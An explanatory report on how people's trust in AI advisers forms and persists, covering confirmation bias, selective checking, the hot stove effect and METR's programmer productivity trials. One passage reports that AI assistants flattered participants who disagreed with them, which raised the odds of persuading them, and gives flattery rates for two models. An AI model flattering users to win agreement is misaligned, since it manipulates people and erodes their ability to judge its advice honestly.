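Professionals should be better able to judge an AI by whether it agrees with them, because agreement is better evidence of an adviser's quality when the user is usually right. Bashkirova and Krpan found that the participants in their triage study who claimed more expertise were more sceptical when the AI contradicted their diagnosis. That is reasonable if they were more accurate, but claimed expertise is an imperfect guide to accuracy. Jones and colleagues found that people who rated themselves as more expert in a subject scored slightly better on it but were no harder to talk out of their answers.

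*Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2024) studied 12 radiographers trained to write diagnoses from X-rays. Each examined 18 sets of images of hands, arms and shoulders. For each set, they saw an AI's heatmap, which highlights the areas that most affected its output, and then its verdict of normal or abnormal. They rated their trust in the AI after the heatmap and again after the verdict. When they had found something abnormal, they trusted the AI more if it agreed with them. The correlation between agreement and trust was between 0.5 and 0.6 for the heatmaps, depending on the statistic, and between 0.3 and 0.4 for the verdicts.

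If the radiographers read the images correctly, the AI earned their trust by being right. We can't tell from the study whether they did, because the researchers had no independent diagnoses and treated the participants' most common answer as the truth. But the radiographers agreed only modestly with each other, scoring 0.23 on the six examinations that all 12 saw, on a standard measure where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The same AI output must therefore have matched some radiographers' readings and contradicted others'.

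The evidence of harm is clearer for pathologists. Rosbach and colleagues found that when AI advice matched pathologists' wrong estimates, it reinforced them. If a hospital introduces an AI as a second opinion and clinicians accept its advice mainly when it matches their own judgement, it will catch few of their errors, and they may still think well of it.

### Confidence, fluency and flattery

People with no opinion of their own can't judge advice by whether they agree with it, so they may rely more on how it sounds. In Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment, advice that began or ended with "I'm sure" had more influence than advice with "I think", with or without feedback. This was partly justified, since two of the four advisers were always right when they said they were sure, and people relied on those two more. Without feedback, though, people may be slow to notice when confidence is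 unwarranted. Pescetelli and Yeung cite work by Sah and colleagues in which confident but wrong advice damaged an adviser's reputation when feedback was easy to get. When it was not, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate.

Fluency is harder to isolate because a conversation is more fluent than a one-line message but also contains reasons, which can be evidence. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, the assistant persuaded 42% of participants in the final round when it could hold a conversation and 17% when it could only state its answer. In the first four rounds, when the assistant disagreed with people who received no feedback, conversations succeeded 81% of the time if the assistant was right and 48% if it was wrong. One-line messages succeeded no more often when the assistant was right than when it was wrong.

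Discussion therefore helps people spot errors, but mainly on questions where they need the least help. Across the four experiments, true answers were an estimated 17 percentage points more persuasive than false ones for people who began 90% confident, and about one point more persuasive for people who began 50% confident.

Jones and colleagues also used a language model to label the tactics in 3,563 conversations. When the assistant's first message flattered a participant who disagreed with it, the odds that the participant came to agree were about 2.5 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 71%. The researchers controlled for how the participant had opened the conversation, but they did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. On comparable questions, GPT-4.5 flattered people in 40% of conversations and GPT-5 in 8%.

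People may also judge an AI more kindly when its answer is good news. Lee (2024), in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, had 238 people play an investment game and then gave them invented predictions about how they would invest in future, supposedly from an AI, astrology and a personality test. The half who got favourable predictions rated them as more valid and more reliable than the half who got unfavourable ones. One explanation is vanity. Another is that many people already think they are sensible investors, so a favourable prediction also agrees with what they believe.

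## Can a mistaken level of trust keep itself in place?

Under the counting rule, mistaken trust wears off with experience, but only if the evidence doesn't depend on what the user already believes. In practice, users often have to interpret results themselves, and they decide which answers to ask for and which to check. If trust influences those decisions, it also influences the evidence that should correct it, and the mistake can then persist however much experience the user gains.

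### When users misread results

*First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models a person who sometimes misreads evidence against their current belief. The model is general but applies easily to AI. Suppose a lawyer wants to know whether an AI is good or poor at legal research, and starts out thinking that both are equally likely. Each answer leaves a favourable or unfavourable impression, which points to the truth with probability θ. If θ is 0.75, a favourable impression multiplies the odds that the AI is good by three, and an unfavourable one divides them by three. The lawyer's belief therefore depends only on the difference between the numbers of favourable and unfavourable impressions.

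Once the lawyer leans one way, they have a probability q of misreading each impression that points the other way. They read supporting impressions correctly. They don't know that they misread anything, and they otherwise follow Bayes' theorem.

Suppose the AI is poor but the lawyer has come to think it is good. The next answer can seem favourable in two ways. It may really leave a favourable impression, which has probability 1 − θ, or it may leave an unfavourable one that the lawyer misreads, which has probability qθ. The mistaken belief tends to strengthen if these add up to more than a half:

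1 − θ + qθ > 1/2, which means q > 1 − 1/(2θ)

At θ = 0.75, the threshold is one third. A lawyer who misreads half of the contrary impressions will see the next answer as favourable 62.5% of the time, although 75% of the answers point the other way. Below the threshold, the lawyer always abandons a mistaken belief eventually and becomes almost certain of the truth, but above it some people never do. The table shows how often someone who starts with an open mind becomes certain of the wrong conclusion after unlimited experience.

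| Chance of misreading contrary evidence (q) | θ = 0.6 | θ = 0.667 | θ = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 34% | 24% | 13% |
| 75% | 38% | 31% | 22% |

Few users start with an open mind, and their initial belief strongly affects what they end up believing. With θ at 0.75 and q at 0.5, someone who begins 75% sure of the wrong conclusion ends up certain of it 48% of the time, while someone who begins 75% sure of the right conclusion ends up certain of the wrong one about 2% of the time. Two users of the same good AI therefore have very different chances of wrongly concluding that it is bad, even though their evidence is equally informative and they are equally prone to misreading it.

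Rabin and Schrag also show that when evidence is very weak, even a slight tendency to misread it will almost always preserve a mistaken starting belief. They doubt that people pay attention to feedback that weak. But people who ask a chatbot about things they don't know, and never learn the correct answers, get feedback that is nearly as weak.

The model assumes that users misread contrary evidence as support. Rabin and Schrag expect the same kind of result if users just overlook it, but it takes twice as much bias. If the lawyer overlooks a share q of contrary impressions, a mistaken belief tends to strengthen only when 1 − θ is greater than (1 − q)θ, so q has to exceed 2 − 1/θ. At θ = 0.75, that is two thirds. A misread error does more damage than an overlooked one because it is not only left out of the count against the AI but also added to the count in its favour.

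A user's history therefore affects how much weight others should give their opinion. For example, two colleagues might each report three favourable impressions of an AI and two unfavourable ones, and both be 75% sure that it is good. One had the favourable impressions first and has liked the AI all along. The other had the unfavourable ones first and changed their mind. If both misread half of the evidence against the view they held at the time, a manager who knows this should put the chance that the AI is good at 40% after listening to the first colleague and 87% after listening to the second. The first colleague has probably misread some bad answers as good, while the second came to like the AI despite a tendency to misread good answers as bad.

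In the strongest experiment on misreading evidence that Rabin and Schrag describe, Darley and Gross had 70 students judge the reading level of a nine-year-old girl. The students first watched a video suggesting that she came from either a well-off or a poor neighbourhood. Those who saw nothing else put her at a school grade of 4.29 if the neighbourhood was well-off and 3.90 if it was poor. Others also watched her answer questions with mixed success, and they put her at 4.67 and 3.71. The same extra evidence widened the gap from 0.39 grades to 0.96. The students did not choose which video to watch, so their existing opinions can't explain the difference.

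There is similar evidence about human advisers. In *Learning and Confirmation Bias*, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018) combined a learning model with an experiment on financial advice and concluded that confirmation bias reinforces clients' first impressions of an adviser. They found that almost two thirds of participants made choices that fitted a model in which people with limited memory use unclear signals to confirm what they already think.

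None of this gives a value of q for people using AI, and q is unlikely to be a single number. Rabin and Schrag keep it constant for simplicity, but they think it may rise as people become more certain. It should also vary with the task. They argue that a teacher can misjudge a pupil's ambiguous answer much more easily than a multiple-choice test. Similarly, a user can hardly misread a program that won't run, but can read vague strategic advice as either shrewd or empty.

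### Counting the same belief twice

It can be reasonable to interpret an unclear result in an AI's favour. Suppose an AI answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, the person checking it answers 80% correctly, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, they will disagree on 23. The AI will be right on 19 of these and the checker on four, so the AI is right in about 83% of their disagreements. A checker who has no way to find out the answer should therefore side with the AI.

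The checker goes wrong afterwards if they record each of those disagreements as a success for the AI. After 100 questions, the record will then show 100 correct answers. Suppose the AI is really right only 70% of the time on this checker's questions. The two will disagree on 38 questions, and the checker will be right on 24 of those. But a checker who still believes the 95% figure will side with the AI every time, so the record will again show 100 out of 100. Because the record would be the same however accurate the AI was, it is no evidence of the AI's accuracy.

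The number of disagreements is evidence, however. A checker who expected 23 and got 38 has reason to suspect that the AI, or the checker, is less accurate than they thought. They could keep some of this information by giving the AI partial credit of 0.83 marks for each disagreement and 0.99 for each agreement. An AI that was right 95% of the time would then earn 95 marks out of 100, and one that was right 70% of the time would earn 93. For the less accurate AI, this lowers the estimate only slightly, but a checker who used the new estimate to mark the next batch would lower it a little further each time.

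In *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2019) call this mistake "double updating". In their model, a person uses their current belief to interpret an unclear result, remembers only the interpretation, and then treats it as new evidence for the belief. Rabin and Schrag make the same distinction using the example of a teacher marking an exam. The teacher can reasonably let what they know of a pupil influence how they mark an unclear answer, but should not then treat the mark as further evidence of the pupil's ability.

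One of Fryer and colleagues' examples shows how quickly this can divide people. In an AI version of it, two users see the same ten answers: three clearly good, two clearly bad and five unclear. A clearly good answer doubles the odds that the AI is good, and a clearly bad one halves them. Good and poor AIs give unclear answers equally often, so those answers should not change the odds.

| User | Before | After, leaving out unclear answers | After, interpreting them by current belief |
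| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truster | 75% sure the AI is good | 86% | 99.5% |
| Sceptic | 25% sure the AI is good | 40% | 2% |

If the truster and the sceptic both leave out the unclear answers, both end up thinking slightly better of the AI. If they instead interpret the unclear answers according to their current beliefs, the truster counts eight good answers out of ten and the sceptic counts three, and each seems to have solid evidence that the other is wrong.

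In this model, a person who always sides with their current belief can become certain of the wrong conclusion if the share of unclear results exceeds 1 − 1/(2p), where p is the probability that a clear result points to the truth. This is Rabin and Schrag's formula with unclear results in place of misreadings. The two versions are equivalent because siding with the current belief turns some contrary evidence into support. In the example, p is two thirds, so the threshold is a quarter, and half of the results are unclear.

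Fryer and colleagues show that interpreting unclear results to fit current belief is close to the best policy for someone who cares mainly about getting the present case right. Someone patient enough would do better to settle unclear results by tossing a coin at first, and to follow their belief only once they have learned more. That would be an odd policy for a person who has to act on the answers. They could more simply act on the most plausible interpretation and leave the result out of the tally, but people in the model can't do this because they don't remember which results were unclear.

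Double updating does not have to end in certainty. In another version of the model, results vary along a scale and users pull each one towards what they expected. If the initial belief carries as much weight as a single result, correct updating reduces its share of the estimate to 1/(t + 1) after t results, so it soon hardly matters. With double updating, its share never falls below a half. A user who expects drafts to score 80 out of 100, when the AI's drafts average 60, would settle at about 70. The first draft would also permanently count for twice as much as the second.

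Fryer and colleagues tested the theory online with 608 people, who read six summaries of research on climate change and six on the death penalty. People at opposite ends of the scale of prior belief differed by about 0.8 standard deviations in how they interpreted the same summaries. More than half of participants moved further from the average belief on at least one topic, though random variation in answers would also push many people away from the average. Beliefs became significantly more spread out on climate change but not on the death penalty. The researchers concede that no experiment of this kind can rule out Bayesian reasoning, since a complicated enough set of prior beliefs could justify almost any response.

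### What unchecked outputs hide

Even a user who reads every result correctly can be misled by which outputs they check. Suppose 10% of an AI's outputs contain an error, and the user catches 80% of errors in the outputs they check. If they treat everything else as correct, then

error rate seen = share checked × share of errors caught × true error rate

A user who checks half of the outputs will see an error rate of 0.5 × 0.8 × 10%, or 4%, while one who checks a tenth will see 0.8%. The second user's AI appears much better only because they check less of its work.

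This would do limited harm if everyone checked a fixed share of outputs, but people who see fewer errors tend to check less, and so see even fewer. In the table, a user starts with a correct estimate of the error rate. Each month they check 5% of outputs for each percentage point of error they expect, then use the error rate they see as the next month's estimate.

| Month | Error rate expected | Share of outputs checked | Error rate seen |
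| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 4% |
| 2 | 4% | 20% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 8% | 0.64% |
| 4 | 0.64% | 3.2% | 0.26% |

By the fourth month the user expects about one error in 156 outputs, but the actual rate is still one in ten. The user did not start out with too much trust or misread anything.

The user could avoid this by choosing outputs to check at random and ignoring the rest when estimating the error rate, as in a random audit. They would then find errors in 8% of the outputs they checked, whether they checked half of all outputs or a tenth. Checking fewer would make the estimate less precise, but not systematically lower. It would still be below the true rate of 10%, because they miss a fifth of the errors in the outputs they check.

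This works only if the user chooses which outputs to check at random. Suppose they instead check the 20 outputs in 100 that look most suspicious, and these contain six of the ten errors. On average, they will find 4.8 of the six. That is 4.8% of all the outputs, which is below the true error rate of 10%, but 24% of the outputs they checked, which is above it.

Checking less is often sensible, because checking takes time. Suppose each check takes two minutes and has an 80% chance of catching an error, and each missed error wastes an hour. With a 10% error rate, checking an output saves 4.8 minutes on average (10% × 80% × 60 minutes), so it is well worth doing. But a user who checks half of the outputs and counts the rest as correct will estimate the error rate at 4% (10% × 50% × 80%). At that rate, a check would save 1.9 minutes, slightly less than the time it takes. The user will therefore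 reasonably conclude from their estimate that they should stop checking, and after that they will find no errors.

Psychologists call this pattern learned carelessness. People who skip a precaution and see no harm come of it skip it more readily next time. This is one cause of complacency, or inadequate monitoring of an automated system. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments and found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the others compete with the automated task for their attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone does not overcome it.

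Selective checking may explain why practice might not help, since practice without checking produces a long record of apparent successes. But Parasuraman and Manzey's explanation centres on attention, and a busy person may fail to monitor a system without having decided that it is reliable. This skews the person's evidence in the same way, because when they later judge how often the system has gone wrong, they will remember only the errors they had time to notice.

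In *Verification Learning Theory*, Trattner (2026) proposes that people are less likely to check an AI's verdict when they think the AI is reliable or the check would take effort, and more likely to when they are confident in their own judgement. In this model, people estimate the AI's reliability by a version of the counting rule in which a stated error rate counts as a certain number of observed answers. A warning therefore has less effect as people see more answers that seem right. If someone gives a warning of 10% errors as much weight as 20 answers, they will expect only 4% after 30 answers that all seem right.

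In Trattner's setting, people receive a correct explanation from an independent source after every verdict, so they learn of the AI's errors whether or not they check. Most users have no such source. Their 30 apparently correct answers may include errors they missed because they had stopped checking, and the warning then loses its effect even though it was accurate. Trattner also cites research by Bahner and colleagues, in which people who had experienced an aid's failures checked its advice more than people who had only been told about them.

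Trattner's theory is mainly about skill. It argues that people learn to judge claims mainly by checking them themselves, so an AI that is always right may teach them less than one they know to be fallible. The theory has not been tested directly, and its support so far comes from simulations and from earlier findings on memory and automation. If it is correct, users who rarely check an AI's claims would also become worse at checking. If they caught 50% of errors instead of 80%, the AI's record would look even better to them.

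### A supervisor who never finds out

A doctor who decides against a biopsy may never find out whether the patient had cancer, just as the college never learns how its rejected applicants would have done. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) analyses a supervisor in this position. The supervisor considers a machine's recommendation alongside their own judgement and acts when the chance that action is needed is high enough. They don't know whether the machine is better or worse than they are, and they revise their opinion of it only after acting, because only then do they learn whether action was needed.

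An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose 10% of patients have cancer, and the supervisor orders a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer exceeds 15%. The machine's errors are independent of the supervisor's.

| Who recommends | Patients with cancer recommended for biopsy | Patients without cancer recommended for biopsy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The machine, if it is better | 90% | 10% |
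| The supervisor | 80% | 15% |
| The machine, if it is worse | 70% | 20% |

With these figures, a supervisor who is more than about 74% sure that the machine is better should follow its recommendation. One who is less than about 27% sure should follow their own judgement, and one in between should order a biopsy only if they and the machine both favour it.

Suppose the machine is better and the supervisor has begun to follow it. It recommends biopsies for 180 of 1,000 patients; 90 of the biopsies find cancer and the other 90 do not. Each cancer found favours "better" by 9 to 7, but each unnecessary biopsy favours "worse" by 2 to 1, so together the results count heavily against the machine. The machine also correctly spares 810 patients a biopsy, when a worse machine would spare only 720, but the supervisor doesn't count this in its favour because nobody confirms that those patients were healthy.

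The supervisor's opinion of the machine therefore falls below 74%, and they start ordering a biopsy only when they agree with the machine that one is needed. Most biopsies now find cancer, about 72 out of 86, so their opinion recovers and they go back to following the machine. Then their opinion falls again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that when action is needed rarely enough, this cycle never ends, so the supervisor never learns that the machine is better and keeps overruling it from time to time. In the example, that happens if no more than about 23% of patients have cancer. If more do, the supervisor eventually learns that the machine is better.

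The opposite mistake can occur when acting is usually the right choice. For example, suppose 60% of a college's applicants would do well, and the college uses a machine with the "worse" figures from the table. Out of 1,000 applicants, the machine recommends 420 who would succeed and 80 who would fail. The college sees mostly successes and takes them as evidence that the machine is the better one. It never finds out that 180 of the applicants it turned away would have succeeded. With these figures, the college may become certain that the worse machine is the better one if more than about 44% of applicants would do well. Below that level, it always learns that the machine is the worse one.

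De Véricourt and Gurkan also prove that a supervisor who made every decision on their own judgement, and only afterwards compared the results with the machine's recommendations, would always learn which was better. Among the patients they chose to test, the supervisor would see both cases where the machine was right to recommend against a biopsy and cases where it was wrong. Learning can fail when the machine's advice influences which patients the supervisor learns about.

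The supervisor in the model is careful but does not use all the available evidence. The better machine recommends biopsies for 18% of patients and the worse one for 25%. Someone who knew those rates could eventually tell the machines apart just by counting recommendations. Real supervisors seldom know the expected rates so precisely. But they often learn about some missed cases later, when untreated patients become ill, which would make the problem less severe than the model suggests.

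The result offers another explanation for behaviour that looks like algorithm aversion. In its account of the research, ESMT Berlin (2023) points out that the setting in which people work can prevent them from learning that a system is better. They may then keep overruling it, which observers tend to attribute to an inherent mistrust of machines.

### People who stop using a system stop learning about it

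People repeat what has worked and avoid what has not, so they keep collecting evidence only about the things they like. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never do so again, but will never sit on a cold one either.

Suppose many people each try an AI that is right 70% of the time. They ask it five questions and stop using it if it gets fewer than three right. About 17% of them will see five correct answers and think too highly of it, but they will keep using it and see it make mistakes. About 16% will see two or fewer correct answers and leave. On average, the people who leave have seen it get 36% right, and they will see no more answers that could change their minds. If everyone else eventually learns the true figure, the average estimate across the whole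 group will settle at about 64%. This is too low, even though each person judged the answers accurately and luck was as likely to make the AI look better as worse, because continued use corrected the overestimates while the people who left kept their low estimates.

This can happen even if people don't give up a system completely. Denrell proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains if they just use the worse-looking option less. A person with a low opinion of a system who cuts back from daily to monthly use still gets evidence that could correct that opinion, but about thirty times more slowly than someone with a high opinion who keeps using it daily.

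*Rationally Biased Learning* (De Lara, 2017) shows that even someone who makes the best possible decision at every step can end up with the same mistake. In its example, a person can either cross long grass, where there may be a snake, or take a safe detour from which they learn nothing. The best policy takes account of both the risk of a bite and what the person would learn from each crossing. Someone who follows it will switch from crossing to the detour only after a bite, and will never switch back.

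How bad do things have to look before they give up? The break-even point is the probability of a bad outcome at which taking the risk and avoiding it are equally good:

break-even probability = (good outcome − avoiding) / (good outcome − bad outcome)

If a good AI draft of a contract saves 30 minutes and a bad one wastes 60, the break-even error rate is 30/90, or one third. Since trying the AI also provides information, an ideal user will persist at least until they think a third of the drafts are bad. Suppose the true share is 20%, so the AI is worth using. Any such user who has given up on it must believe that at least a third of its drafts are bad, and so overestimates its error rate. De Lara calls this the Biased Learning Theorem. It also covers users who never tried the AI because they expected too many errors.

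De Lara's ideal user is right to give up, given what they know. But anyone who later surveys former users will find that they all have too low an opinion of the AI, and may mistake their agreement for strong evidence. In the model, the risk also stays the same, but real AI products change, often for the better, so a former user's opinion can become less accurate every year through no fault of their own.

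Several of the experiments on how trust changes could not have detected this effect. For example, Biswas and colleagues let participants see how the AI had done even when they chose to answer for themselves. Distrustful participants therefore kept receiving evidence that they would have missed outside the laboratory.

### When each mistake corrects itself

The hot stove effect implies that excessive trust corrects itself and excessive distrust does not. Selective checking seems to imply the reverse, since trusting users stop looking for errors while suspicious users keep finding out how the system performs. Both can be true because they rest on different assumptions about what users learn. The hot stove models assume that anyone who uses the system finds out how well it did, whereas under selective checking users find this out only if they check the output.

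| What the user finds out | Too much trust | Too little trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether every output was right, used or not | Corrects itself | Corrects itself |
| Whether the outputs they used were right | Corrects itself | Persists if they stop using the AI |
| Only the errors they catch by checking | Can persist or grow | Falls if they keep using and checking the AI, but may turn into too much trust |
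| Mostly unclear results | Can persist or grow | Can persist or grow |

The same AI can belong in different rows for different tasks. If it writes code that won't run, the programmer finds out at once, so excessive trust in its code will not last long. If it puts a plausible but wrong figure in a report, the reader may never notice. A user could therefore judge the risk of the first kind of error well and badly underestimate the risk of the second, while thinking of both as experience with the same system.

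Outside events can also correct both kinds of mistake. Excessive trust may last until an error has obvious consequences, as when the Royal Majesty ran aground, but then the correction comes only after the harm is done. Distrust isn't corrected this way, because people don't see good answers from an AI they don't use. They may still see a colleague use it successfully, or work for an employer that requires it.

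An employee who distrusts an AI but has to use it can come to trust it too much, even if they check nearly everything at first. Suppose they expect errors in 20% of outputs, when the real figure is 10%, and follow the same monthly routine as the user in the earlier table. In the first month, they check every output, catch 80% of the errors and see an error rate of 8%, which is already below the real figure. In the second month, they check only 40% of outputs and see a rate of 3.2%.

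## Why did programmers report time savings that measurement did not find?

Users judge an AI by whether its answers are right and by how much time it saves them. Working out the time saved means comparing how long a job took with how long it would have taken without the AI, and users only see the first. A programmer could therefore catch every error in an AI's code and still misjudge how much time it saved.

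In early 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial to measure how much time AI tools saved experienced programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported that the tools made the programmers slower, although the programmers believed the tools had made them faster.

### Three figures from one trial

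The 16 developers in the study worked on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer changes to. They had contributed to their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For most of the 246 tasks, METR used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developer could use AI. Developers who were allowed to use it mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They could ignore the AI if they thought it wouldn't help.

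The programmers forecast an average of about 112 minutes per task without AI and 85 minutes with it, a saving of 24%. METR also described the trial to 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts, who predicted larger average savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

The developers logged how long they spent on each task, and METR estimated the effect of AI from

log(T) = α + β · A + δ · log(F)

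where T is the time the task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The percentage change in time is then e^β − 1. It came to an increase of 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Including F matters because the coin tosses happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. A simple comparison of average times would have shown an increase of 34%.

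In the trial's exit survey, METR asked each developer for one number describing AI's effect on their speed across all their tasks, where 2 meant twice as fast and 0.5 meant half as fast. METR averaged the answers, giving more weight to developers who had done more tasks, and got an estimated time saving of 20%.

Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 minutes with it. A developer who thinks the AI cut the time by 20% must believe the task would have taken 149 minutes without it, about 50% longer than it really would have.

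### What the developers misjudged

The developers logged their working time accurately. METR checked the logs against screen recordings, and the slowdown on the recorded tasks was 25% by the recordings and 24% by the logs. The developers were also fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it.

The programmers' forecasts were too high overall, but they had some idea of which tasks suited AI. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they had forecast a time saving of at least a third, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank.

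The developers' belief may be less mistaken than it looks, because they may have done more work on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast time on those tasks, though this difference could be chance (p = 0.16). If the extra code was useful, the same work would have taken longer by hand. But the extra code could also be padding, and developers who said that AI had led them to expand their tasks had a smaller slowdown than the others, which counts against this explanation.

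Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers already knew their code well, the projects were large and complex, the AI lacked unwritten information about each project, and its output was unreliable, with developers accepting fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The fifth reason was the developers' over-optimism about AI. If they had known that AI was slowing them down, they could have stopped using it, so their mistaken belief may have contributed to the slowdown. This is an inference, because the researchers did not vary what developers believed.

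### Why experience did not correct the belief

METR tested possible reasons for the slowdown, but those tests don't explain why the developers thought they had been faster. This may be partly because each developer had very little evidence to judge from. The average participant did about eight tasks with AI and seven without, and the tasks varied widely in difficulty. From the width of the trial's confidence interval, we roughly estimate that even with perfect records of their own work, such a developer would have had a 95% interval running from taking about a third less time with AI to taking more than twice as long. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant reports that their individual estimate ranged from a 40% speed-up to a 200% slowdown.

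When the evidence is this weak, the final estimate depends mostly on the starting belief. Suppose a developer's initial best guess is that AI saves them 24% of their time, and they are 95% sure that the saving is between 5% and 39%. If their own records then show a 19% slowdown with the uncertainty just described, Bayes' theorem lowers their best guess only to about 20%, which is what the developers reported on average. The small change from 24% to 20% is therefore not proof of biased learning, although this calculation doesn't show that the developers reasoned this way. Their main mistake may have been being too sure at the start.

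Chance alone would have led some developers to overestimate the time savings and others to underestimate them, so something else must have pushed their beliefs in the same direction. The experts, who did not take part, had similar expectations, which suggests that the optimism came partly from AI's general reputation. The experiments with sham AIs show that people can credit an AI with help it never gave.

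Other explanations are conjecture:

- **Ease mistaken for speed.** In the discussion of the participant's post, one commenter suggests that people may judge how productive they were by how good they feel at the end of the day. Some of METR's developers said that working with AI took less effort, but others noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, so they probably got something from it besides speed.
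- **Costs that are hard to notice.** The screen recordings show that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9% of it reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it. A developer may remember the typing that the AI saved and forget many short delays.
- **Distraction.** The participant describes a past habit of looking at social media while the AI worked, and staying there long after it had finished. The participant says this happened much less during the trial, though the recordings do show somewhat more idle time with AI.
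- **Memory.** METR held some exit interviews as late as six weeks after a developer's last task. If the survey came equally late, those developers had to reconstruct weeks of work.

A large survey gives some reason to doubt that people simply confuse liking a tool with saving time. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) reports answers from 2,898 engineers about GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Nearly 400 were very satisfied with Copilot although they thought it saved them only 30 minutes a week. More than 100 thought it saved them over two hours a week but were neutral or dissatisfied. Many people can evidently judge their satisfaction and the time saved separately, but liking a tool might still inflate their time estimates a little.

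### A trial in which programmers guessed too low

In an earlier trial of Copilot, programmers underestimated how much it helped them. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues recruited 95 freelance programmers in 2022 and asked them to write a simple web server as quickly as possible. A randomly chosen 45 of them could use Copilot. Those who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it, so Copilot cut the time by 55.8%. Its users estimated afterwards that it had made them 35% more productive.

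Peng and colleagues compare users' 35% estimate directly with the measured 55.8%, but the first is a gain in productivity and the second is a saving in time. Someone who is 35% more productive finishes a job in 1/1.35, or 74%, of the time, which is a saving of 26%. Users therefore underestimated Copilot by more than the paper's comparison suggests. Even if they meant that they had saved 35% of the time, their estimate was too low. However, the trial was small, and the confidence interval for the true saving runs from 21% to 89%, so the users may have been about right.

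The programmers without Copilot watched a one-minute video about it and also estimated 35%. The users' estimate therefore need not have come from using Copilot. The table shows both trials on the same scale.

| Trial | Change in time expected without experience of the tool on the task | Change reported afterwards | Change measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copilot, 2022 | −26% | −26% | −56% |
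| METR, early 2025 | −24% | −20% | +19% |

The measured effects in the two trials differ by 75 percentage points, but the reported effects differ by only six. People in both trials seem to have given a moderately favourable figure regardless of the tool's measured effect. Two trials with different tools, tasks and people can't establish this as a rule, but they show why an average self-report may be a poor measure of the true saving.

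Perceived time savings can also differ from measured ones outside programming. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes a study of 252 physicians who used AI to listen to consultations and draft their notes. Most of them (86.5%) thought they were spending less time on notes. Heavier use of the AI was associated with modest measured savings, about 30 seconds per scheduled hour for every 10-percentage-point rise in the share of visits where physicians used it. But the savings physicians perceived had no overall association with the changes researchers measured, so individual physicians could not tell how much time the AI had saved them.

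*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026), a review of research on coding assistants, found that results based on people's opinions were largely positive, while objective measurements included many more neutral and negative results. This fits a general tendency to overestimate, but the studies used 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, so some of the disagreement could arise because researchers asked people about one thing and measured another.

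### The slowdown does not describe current tools

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they consider its results unreliable. Ten developers returned from the first trial, and 47 new ones joined. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the returning developers' time by 18% (interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and the new developers' time by 4% (interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase).

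These figures are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people.

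Suppose all of a developer's tasks take equally long by hand, and AI cuts that time by 10% on half of them and by 70% on the other half. AI then saves 40% overall. If the developer keeps every task with a 70% saving out of the trial, the trial will find a saving of only 10%.

Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they had trouble saying how long a task took. METR concludes that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that the trial is very weak evidence of how much more. The 19% slowdown comes from developers who knew their code extremely well and used early-2025 tools, so it does not show how AI affects programmers today.

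The developers who refuse to work without AI may be right about how much it helps them. But because they no longer do comparable tasks by hand, they stop collecting evidence that could show they are wrong. They can only compare their work with AI to their memory of how long such tasks used to take.

Newer evidence points to larger gains, though it doesn't measure individual savings directly. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Under standard economic assumptions, Kwa calculates that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion. METR later found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier,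 according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). That figure describes a whole company, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

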